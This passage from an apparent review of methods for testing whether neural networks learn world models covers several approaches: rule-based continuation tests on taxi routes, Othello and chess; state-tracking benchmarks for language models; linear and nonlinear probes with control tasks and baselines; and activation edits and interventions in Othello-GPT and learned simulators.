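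They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which makes the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, although the intersection at the end of both routes remained readable in 99.8% of cases. The score depends heavily on the remaining distance, so it doesn't purely measure whether the model recognises that two routes have ended in the same place.

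Some of this follows from the scoring. If each of the 30 sampled continuations has 40 moves, the pair has to pass 1,200 checks. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about one in 1,700 checks would lower the score to 50%.

Beckmann and colleagues also offer an explanation for the strange map. The pairs that Vafa and colleagues sampled were typically 32 moves apart, while the random walks in training typically began nine moves from their destination. In a fresh set of generated routes, positions with at least 60 moves behind and at least 20 to go made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of the routes that left the street network. Errors concentrated like this would distort the map more than random errors would, even if the model has most streets right. The finding that the model gives illegal directions on unfamiliar trips still holds, but the inference from those directions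 to a bad internal map is much weaker.

Training also affects the results. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Their ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid with a 75% chance of random detours. Their own method, which also trains the network to predict its next internal state, raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. Another method, which predicts several future tokens jointly, scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87% of its routes were valid with detours, slightly more than for the ordinary transformer. So a better compression score does not guarantee better handling of detours.

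The shortest-path model has proved harder to improve. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) closely reproduced its scores, getting 0.108 on compression and 69.2% valid routes at a 1% detour rate. Training the model to predict eight tokens ahead, with an extra term to keep its internal states consistent, raised these only to 0.143 and 73.3%. But distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, as the model also became more likely to treat different states alike. Random walks cover the network far more thoroughly than shortest routes do, and this coverage seems to matter more than the training method.

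### Othello and chess

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in two versions of Othello-GPT. One had learned from random legal games, the other from championship games.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random (synthetic) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

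The synthetic model comes close to recovering the rules. The championship model never passes the compression test, even though the two perform similarly on the next-token test and the state probe.

Champions avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence of whether a bad move is legal. The order of moves may also help identify who is playing. Two players who reach the same board by different openings may continue differently, and a good predictor of championship play could use that difference. The compression test would count doing so as an error. The detours are better evidence that something is wrong, because the model fails to produce legal games once play leaves its usual course.

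Chess is a harder test of the same weakness. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on either random games or games played by humans and computers. On held-out games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The researchers then had an adversary play White against them. At each turn, the adversary picks the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeds if the model makes an illegal move at any point in the game.

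Against a standard model trained on ten million random games, this strategy succeeded in 97% of games, compared with 67% for playing random legal moves. Always choosing the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, the tactic behind the adversarial detours in the taxi study, succeeded in 52%. A model that performs well despite such detours may therefore still fail against an opponent that looks for its errors directly.

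A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did better when games started from openings in its training data. The adversary beat it in about 39% of those games, but the figure rose to 86% after 60 random legal moves. The model had apparently avoided defeat by steering towards familiar positions. Many of the models also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules stay the same.

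A single illegal reply in a long game counts as a success, so these success rates are not error rates per move. They show whether someone can find a legal game that leads the model to an illegal reply, which the held-out score does not measure. This matters more than the held-out score when an illegal output would be harmful and other people can influence the inputs.

### Language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. These low scores reflect that the models often gave different answers about which further statements were possible after two sets of statements that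 left the same arrangements open. The models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

In a related test, the model has to write out the state. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real chess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the resulting board. Counting correct squares would be misleading, because a board that lacks only a king is more than 98% correct but makes no sense as a chess position. The researchers instead played random legal moves from the model's board and checked whether they were also legal on the true one. The share of four-move sequences that were legal on the true board fell from about 0.6 in the shortest games to 0.015 in the longest. The chance of a legal next move stayed close to one at every length, so a next-token test would not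 have shown the decline.

The newest results come from StateBench, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced in November. It gives a model a long list of changes to some variables and asks for their final values. There are four levels of difficulty:

- each variable gets a value that never changes
- a new value can replace an old one (x = 4, later x = 2)
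- a variable can change by an amount that depends on its current value (x = x + 5)
- two variables can swap values

GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The difference is probably due to how long errors last. When a new value replaces an old one, it removes any earlier error about that variable, while an error in a running total or a series of swaps carries through to the end. By the benchmark's own count, the two harder levels had far more steps at which a changed value could affect the final answer.

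StateBench scores can't be compared directly with the puzzle scores, because StateBench checks one final answer rather than a set of continuations. The way a problem is presented can also affect the result. In the same study, smaller pretrained models were nearly perfect on the easiest level in one text format but close to chance when the same problems appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. An evaluator who uses only one format may be measuring how well the model reads that format.

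### How the threshold changes the scores

The compression and distinction scores depend on ε, the probability above which a token counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests on smaller samples with other values. For the random-walk model they found:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
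| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As the threshold falls, the model accepts more and begins to resemble the Connect-4 model that accepts everything. Its compression score rises, but its distinction recall drops sharply. No threshold in the table gives a perfect score on all three measures, which suggests that the model had not fully recovered the rules. How far it fell short is less clear, because it fails about a fifth of the compression tests at 0.0001 and more than four fifths at 0.1. Evaluators should report results at several thresholds, and a ranking of models tested in the same way is more trustworthy than any single score.

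Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by checking only the move the model selects. Their method also works for environments too complex for a finite automaton. But it can't detect when a model doesn't know some of the legal moves, because a model passes if it always selects a legal one.

Both approaches need someone to supply the rules. For Othello, chess or a street map, a short program can list every legal continuation. Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is environments whose rules are unknown or more complicated. When a robot pushes a cup, no program can list the permitted next camera images, and the same push may have several possible results. A set of legal continuations would also be too coarse, because the robot needs to predict how likely the cup is to fall, not just whether it could.

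## Reading the environment's state from internal activations

Probing requires less knowledge of the environment than testing predictions against its rules. The evaluator has to know the true state behind each recorded input, but doesn't need a list of legal continuations. For example, a laboratory that can measure a cup's position can probe a robot's model for that position.

### The procedure

1. Choose a state variable, such as the contents of D4 in Othello.
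2. Run the model on many inputs. For each one, record the activations at a chosen layer and position, together with the variable's true value.
3. Fit a probe to most of these pairs.
4. Score the probe on the rest.
5. Compare the score with controls, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

The evaluator usually repeats this for every layer, because the model may compute the variable only partway through. The held-out data must also be separate from the probe's training data. Two positions from the same Othello game can share most of their board, so holding out whole games is safer than holding out single positions. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed language models for the release dates of songs, films and books, and kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split.

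A linear probe for D4 computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, and W is a grid of weights with one row each for "black", "white" and "empty". Each row gives a score, the weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. If the variable is a number, such as a latitude, the probe outputs the weighted sum itself.

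A common nonlinear probe adds one step in the middle:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can capture.

If a linear probe succeeds, the network has already done most of the computation needed to obtain the variable, and its later layers could also read the result linearly. A nonlinear probe can find variables stored in more complicated forms, but it can also do some of the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In Othello, such a probe could recover the list of moves and compute the board from it, so its success would not be evidence that the network had computed the board.

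It is often useful to fit both linear and nonlinear probes and compare them. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong for the score and the positions of objects. Linear probes read these variables almost as well as nonlinear ones, so the simulators seem to store them in a simple form.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained the main version of Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. Each of its eight layers outputs 512 activations for each move in the game. On unseen games, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

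They then fitted probes to each layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, but an untrained network gives a better baseline, because even random weights preserve some information about which moves are in the input. A probe that found every occupied square but guessed the colours would be wrong on about half of the occupied squares, or roughly 26% of the time. The nonlinear probes on the untrained network had error rates close to this.

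| Error rates across the layers | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 26.7–28.9% | 23.6–24.3% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4–26.4% | 9.4–12.8% | 1.7–11.3% |

The linear probes barely improved on the baseline. The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer of the network trained on random games. Since the same kind of probe did so badly on the untrained network, the probe probably wasn't computing the colours from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

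### "Mine" and "yours"

The second half of that conclusion depends on how the discs are labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best linear probe was 99.6% accurate. With "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe was 75.0% accurate and a nonlinear one 98.7%.

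For example, suppose the network stores two numbers. The first is +1 if the disc on D4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1, and no weighted sum of them can reproduce that product. A linear probe that treats a positive first number as "black" will be right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. A nonlinear probe can compute the product and recover the colour.

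A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose the wrong description. People describe a disc by its colour, but the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves only needs to track whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. It makes sense to try descriptions that suit the task before concluding that a variable is missing. Trying many descriptions raises the chance that one succeeds by luck, so the final score should come from data that wasn't used to choose the description.

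Later work has found the same encoding in related networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on variants of the rules and on mixtures of games, and linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) refines the probe by treating the square and the disc's owner as distinct concepts, whereas earlier work fitted a separate probe for each square.

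The network doesn't always base its moves on its internal board, even when that board is accurate. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The network may have a shortcut for late positions, where most empty squares are legal. It still seems to use the board late in the game, though, because changing the board in its activations changed its predictions.

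### Checking the probe and the input

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

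| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units (the numbers it computes in its middle step) barely lowers its accuracy and makes it far more selective. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

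*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the ideal strategy. A better control reproduces the shortcut that the evaluator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position in the chain. In Othello, squares fill up as the game goes on, so an evaluator could shuffle the labels for D4 among boards with the same move number.

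High selectivity isn't enough to show that a network computed a property, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the activations encode that property. A control task can detect a probe that memorises, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer was already obvious from the input.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this directly. The floor is the best score that a predictor can get from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score from the whole input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

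share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg re-examined four influential studies that had used probes to find information about geography, the Othello board, truth and user demographics inside language models. Some of the claims held up against a baseline that used only the input text, but the text itself largely accounted for others.

The correction can also show that a model has not got worse, even though its raw probe score has fallen. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for a quantity they needed to weight the studies correctly. On unfamiliar data, the largest model's probe score fell from an R² of 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score went from 78% to 82% of the way from floor to ceiling, so the network was extracting about the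 same share of the available information as before.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

In the most discussed probing study of ordinary language models, Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the Llama 2 models, released in 2023, represent locations and dates. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with smaller sets of American places, places in New York City, creative works and news headlines. They ran each name or headline through the models, recorded the activations at its last token, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or the date from those activations.

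In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for the year a historical figure died. They did much worse on New York City (0.36), where many of the places are obscure. Nonlinear probes were only slightly better.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a linear probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country and place every city at its country's centre, producing a decent world map from a model that has no map. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to the true location, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the error from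 0.07 to 0.16, still much better than chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could instead store larger regions that cross borders.

A more basic control is to try the same probes without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did this with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. It represented each name by averaging the embeddings of its words. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years.

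Llama 2 does much better, mostly because it gets the country or century right. Within a country or century, every representation Barenholtz tested ordered the items poorly. This is consistent with the test on missing countries, which mainly shows that the model has some information about countries' relative positions. Much of the remaining advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Static embeddings with a separate entry for each Wikipedia article matched the smallest Llama 2 model on death years, but on coordinates they matched only Pythia-2.8B, a weaker model.

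### How word statistics produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such simple embeddings contain maps at all. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. If two words were unrelated, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). For words that name times or places, the researchers assume that any departure from this depends only on how far apart the two are:

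P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

In that case, January and March appear together more often than chance by the same factor as June and August. Karkada and colleagues found that real text fits this pattern well.

Standard word embeddings approximately store the strongest patterns in a table of log[P(i, j) / P(i)P(j)]. In the part of the table that covers the months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, because the calendar wraps around. The patterns in such a table are waves, and the slowest waves are the strongest because the function C changes smoothly with distance. The slowest pair gives month number k the coordinates

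(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

which puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places produce slow waves across the map. A linear probe can add up a few of these waves to approximate a year or a latitude, and Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on its error that shrinks as the probe receives more waves. They found similar shapes in the activations of large language models.

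Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from their Wikipedia statistics, and the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The researchers left out "May" because it has other meanings. Other words also follow the seasons. "Ski", for example, appears near "December" more often than near "August". The time of year acts as a hidden variable that affects the frequencies of many words, so removing a few entries from the co-occurrence table hardly changes its strongest patterns.

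This undermines one argument for the claim that language models learn a model of the world. Finding a map in the activations doesn't show that the network has learned anything beyond word statistics, because those statistics already contain a rough map. But the map still describes the world. Neighbouring places share weather, languages and history, so texts about them share words, and a system that compresses those texts can recover where the places are. Karkada and colleagues therefore give a plausible account of how a network could learn a hidden variable that nobody labelled.

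Fixed facts, such as a city's location or a dead person's dates, are only one part of a world model, and probing for them can't reveal whether a model tracks changes of state. Gurnee and Tegmark make a similar point when they call their maps ingredients of a world model rather than a causal model. Othello-GPT is stronger evidence of state tracking because the owner of square D4 depends on the order of the moves, which an average of fixed embeddings would discard. To test a language model's grasp of a situation, an evaluator should therefore choose a variable that changes during the text and include static embeddings among the controls.

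### Probing for part of the state

The probes so far have looked for complete descriptions, such as all 64 squares or a full pair of coordinates. But a model trained for a task may keep only what the task needs. Li, Cao and Cheung point out in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024) that Othello is a poor test of this, because the legal moves reveal most of the board. A network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would still keep nearly everything.

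One task was designed so that choosing the best next action requires less information than predicting the result of any possible action. A text describes a row of containers, the objects in them, and the arrangement the user wants. The model has to list the actions that produce that arrangement: moving left or right, picking up an object, or putting one down. Prediction requires the location of every object, while choosing the next action requires only the next object to handle and the direction to go.

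Li, Cao and Cheung probed several language models as the models produced their answers, and rescaled the scores so that 0% matches random guessing and 100% is perfect. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model solved 3% of the problems with only two examples to follow, and 88% after further training on the task.

| What the probe reads | Before training on the task | After |
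| --- | --- | --- |
| Which objects are in each container | 4% | 8% |
| The agent's own location | 17% | 98% |
| Objects in the container beside the agent | 44% | 91% |
| The next object to handle | 12% | 80% |
| The direction of that object | 18% | 92% |

Training greatly improved the probes for facts that help to choose an action, but hardly changed the one for the full arrangement. In a version of the task where the model also had to paint objects, the probes could partly recover whether a nearby object was the wrong colour, scoring 38%, compared with 0% when colour didn't matter.

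The low score for the full arrangement may be misleading, because these probes read the activations at the position where the model chooses its next action. When Li, Cao and Cheung instead probed the activations at the words for the objects, they could recover each object's container with a score of about 95%. The information was still in the network, but not in the activations at the position where the model chose its action. An evaluator who probes a single position may therefore wrongly conclude that a model has lost information it can still access.

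### Probes and judgments of valid actions

Language-model planners also show how far a probe's results can differ from a model's output. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, on Blocksworld, in which an arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and on a problem that involves delivering packages by plane. They compared three kinds of training plans: random walks, random walks that never return to an earlier state, and optimal or near-optimal plans. Planners trained on each kind produced valid plans for at least 97% of new problems of the same size.

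The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action. Linear probes separated the valid actions from the invalid ones almost perfectly, with an F1 score near 1. F1 accounts for both missed valid actions and false alarms, which matters here because often more than 90% of the actions are invalid. Probes for individual facts about the state varied more in accuracy. They were perfect at detecting whether the arm was empty, but did poorly at detecting which block was on top of which. Part of the difference may arise because the arm is empty about half the time, while any particular pair of blocks is rarely stacked.

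Emami and colleagues then checked whether the planners gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. In Blocksworld, this was true for about 80% of plans after training on ordinary random walks, 36% after walks without repeated states, and only 9% after optimal plans. The probes still did well on all three planners. A planner trained on optimal plans puts nearly all its probability on the action it chooses and almost none on the other valid actions. Its probabilities therefore depend more on which action it will choose than on which actions the rules allow, as with the taxi model trained on shortest routes.

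The two measures also diverged on harder problems. The planners had trained with three to five blocks, and Emami and colleagues tested them with six to ten. The probes still separated valid from invalid actions well. But the planner trained on ordinary random walks, which had ranked actions best on familiar problems, could no longer rank them reliably and reached no goals. The other two planners solved more than half of the six-block problems but few or none of the ten-block ones.

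## Testing cause and effect by intervention

Researchers can change a network's activations to test whether it uses the facts that a probe reads from them. They can also change the simulated conditions, for example by pushing a cup harder or warming part of the atmosphere, to test whether the model predicts the right consequences.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. The imagined Othello network, for example, used its board but ignored diagonals. A weather model might respond correctly to extra heat even if no one knows which of its activations represent temperature.

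### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its board as follows.

1. Choose a partial game, a square, and new contents for that square. After "E3, D3", for instance, D4 could change from white to black.
2. Run the network on the original list of moves up to a chosen layer, and take the activations at the last move.
3. Adjust those activations until the probe reports the altered board.
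4. Let the network compute the next layer from the adjusted activations, then adjust the result in the same way. Repeat this up to the last layer.
5. Count the legal moves on the altered board, take the same number of the network's top-ranked moves, and compare the two sets.

The adjustment in step 3 repeats this update a few times:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, and B′ is the altered board. The loss L gets smaller as the probe assigns more probability to B′. The derivative of L shows how L would change with a small increase in each activation, and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same calculation but changes the probe's weights instead of the activations.

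In the example, six moves are legal on the altered board: C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6. A network unaffected by the edit would still rank the five moves from C2 to C6 highest, including C4, which is now illegal. If its sixth-ranked move were also illegal, its top six would include two illegal moves and omit two legal ones, D2 and D6, for a total of four errors.

The two boards share most of their legal moves, so the error count is fairly low even when the edit has no effect on the network's predictions. The null comparison measures that count by scoring the unedited network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board.

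Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with one addition per layer:

x′ = x + αd

The vector d comes from their linear probe and points towards "mine", "yours" or "empty" for one square. The researcher adds the "mine" direction for D4 to turn that square black on Black's turn. This method can also erase a disc. Each row of the table gives the average number of errors per case over 1,000 cases.

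| Edit | No edit (null comparison) | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector, change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every wrong move in the network's list takes the place of a right one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves. The unreachable boards are the harder test, because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have memorized which moves are legal on them. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect results from editing along probe directions.

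Li and colleagues then used the edit to find which squares matter for a given move. They edited each square in turn and recorded how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if that network predicts which moves experts prefer.

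### Does the board matter less late in the game?

Nanda and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison suggested that the network may have a shortcut for late positions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, investigated this by editing the network. They chose two possible next moves, A and B, from the same position, gave the network B, and edited one layer so that the probe's output matched the board after A. If the network uses the board at that layer, its scores should become similar to those it gives after actually receiving A.

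The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in the game the network may fall back on "surface statistics", since few continuations remain. But when Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions that occurred after move 30, the average error still fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

The two results may be compatible, because Hazineh and colleagues edited a single layer, while Nanda and colleagues edited several. Editing several layers shows that the network can still use its representation of the board late in the game, but not how much the unedited network depends on it, since a strong edit could override a shortcut that the network normally mostly relies on. A more direct test would remove the board information late in the game and measure how many legal moves the network then gets wrong.

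Hazineh and colleagues also trained a one-layer network that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of its board, but editing the board did not change its moves as expected. The edit may have failed because it came after the only layer, when only the final scoring of moves remained, so the result doesn't establish that the network ignores the board the probe reads. The edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network also failed, although the probe was near its most accurate there. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of later computation that could use the edited board.

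### The "bag of heuristics"

The edits reveal little about how the network computes the board state or derives the legal moves from it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research training programme, examined both steps. It tentatively concludes that the network has no compact algorithm for either, and instead combines many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board.

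One of these rules applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It pushes the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 is "mine", and later layers correct the reading.

To study the step from board to moves, the researchers listed 1,036 patterns, each a line of discs that makes a particular move legal. They then looked for neurons (single units inside a layer) that are active when any one of a small group of patterns is on the board. They found 610 neurons whose activity matched their groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.99. Such neurons in three middle layers covered about three quarters of all patterns.

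The researchers then switched these neurons off one at a time. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there reduce it when active. The small effect in the middle layers fits the idea that many rules contribute to each prediction.

These rules are compatible with the finding that the network uses a board if some of them work out the board and others read it. They would contradict that finding if they led straight from the list of moves to the legal replies, but then changing the board in the activations should have left the predictions alone, and it didn't. The bag-of-heuristics report also divides the network's task into working out the board and reading it. It gives rebuilding the network by hand from such rules as a goal, and success would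 strengthen the evidence for an internal board.

The network's design also favours local rules. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer updating the board one move at a time would need as many layers as the game has moves, which can be up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel.

Researchers still dispute whether the network's knowledge is general. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that the network uses its internal board, after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the linear-probe result. But she doubts whether that board is abstract. Rules tied to squares such as A4 couldn't easily adapt to a 10×10 board, while a person who knows the rules of Othello could play on one straight away. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that one model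 can contain both crude heuristics and more general mechanisms, so it is more useful to ask which of them handles a given task. The board edits can't settle this for Othello-GPT, because they were all made on the 8×8 board, where rules tied to particular squares work.

### How an edit can mislead

**Unnatural activations.** An edit may push the activations to values that never occur when the network runs normally, and the output may then change because the edit disrupted the network. One control is to copy in activations from another input where the fact is different, such as a game in which D4 is black. The two inputs should otherwise be as similar as possible, since the copy can carry over their other differences too. A second control is a random edit of the same size. If random edits change the output in the same way, the effect does not depend on the direction chosen for the original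 edit. Disruption is an unlikely explanation for the Othello results, because a disrupted network would rarely produce exactly the legal moves of another board.

**Side effects.** All 64 squares share the same 512 activations, so an edit to D4 may also alter C5. A researcher can check for this by reading the other squares after the edit and by testing predictions that should stay the same. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing other squares. In a version that began editing at the fifth layer, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on its strength, so the penalty didn't clearly help. The error count covers the whole set of legal moves, so it already includes side effects that alter the predictions.

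**Later layers can undo an edit.** Li and colleagues changed the colour of square C4 at the fifth layer, but by the sixth the probe read the old colour again. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use unedited information from earlier ones, or that the network may repair its own computations. The control is to probe every layer after the edit and report results for different choices of edited layers. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a failed edit for evidence that the network doesn't use its representation of the board.

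A successful edit can also appear to fail when the output has more than one cause. After "E3, D3", Black can play C3 because it traps D3 and D4, either of which is enough to make the move legal. Turning D4 black leaves C3 legal, so a researcher who checked only that move would see no effect. The test has to include moves whose legality depends on the edited disc.

### Following one change through later predictions

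In a learned simulator, the effect of an edit may also fade over the rest of the rollout. *RolloutFaith* tests whether a single internal correction still helps after the editing stops. It covers three simulators (DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM) on the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun, and Cartpole.

The simulator starts from real observations and makes four predictions. The researchers edit its activations during the fifth, then let it make eight more without further edits. An unedited copy receives the same actions and the same random noise, so any difference between the two rollouts comes from the edit. The reference edit replaces the simulator's activations with those it computes from the real observation at that moment. Its effect measures how much a good correction could achieve.

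In one CoinRun example, the reference edit raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, the edited rollout was 70.0% accurate and the unedited one 61.3%, so about a third of the initial advantage remained. Averaged over the eight later steps, the reference edit improved predictions in all nine combinations of simulator and task. In six of the nine, the average improvement was smaller than the immediate one.

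The researchers also tested ten editing methods that compute a correction without the real observation. The best did worse than the reference edit in eight of the nine combinations. Many edits that had helped on validation data did harm on new episodes or levels. The researchers could tell why an editor failed by giving the reference edit the same size as the fitted one. In one case the editor's edits were too small, and in another they pointed in the wrong direction. Because both failures came from the editor, neither would justify concluding that the simulator does not use the information the researcher tried to change.

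To find out how the effect of an edit lasts, the researchers restored one part of the simulator's state to its unedited value a step after the edit. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest image removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, restoring the recurrent memory, which the model updates at each step, eliminated the effect. In STORM, restoring either the current state or the stored history weakened it. A lasting correction therefore has to change a different part of each model.

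These results are about corrections towards what really happened. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for hypothetical changes. After one edit, the model must continue by itself for 12 steps and roughly match the path that a simulator with the right physics produces when the changed fact is true.

### Real and imagined effects of an action

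The simplest way to change the conditions is to change the action. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) started each trial from one real state and took the same actions in the environment and the model. The main task was Cheetah, in which a simulated animal runs, and the variable of interest was its torso speed five steps later.

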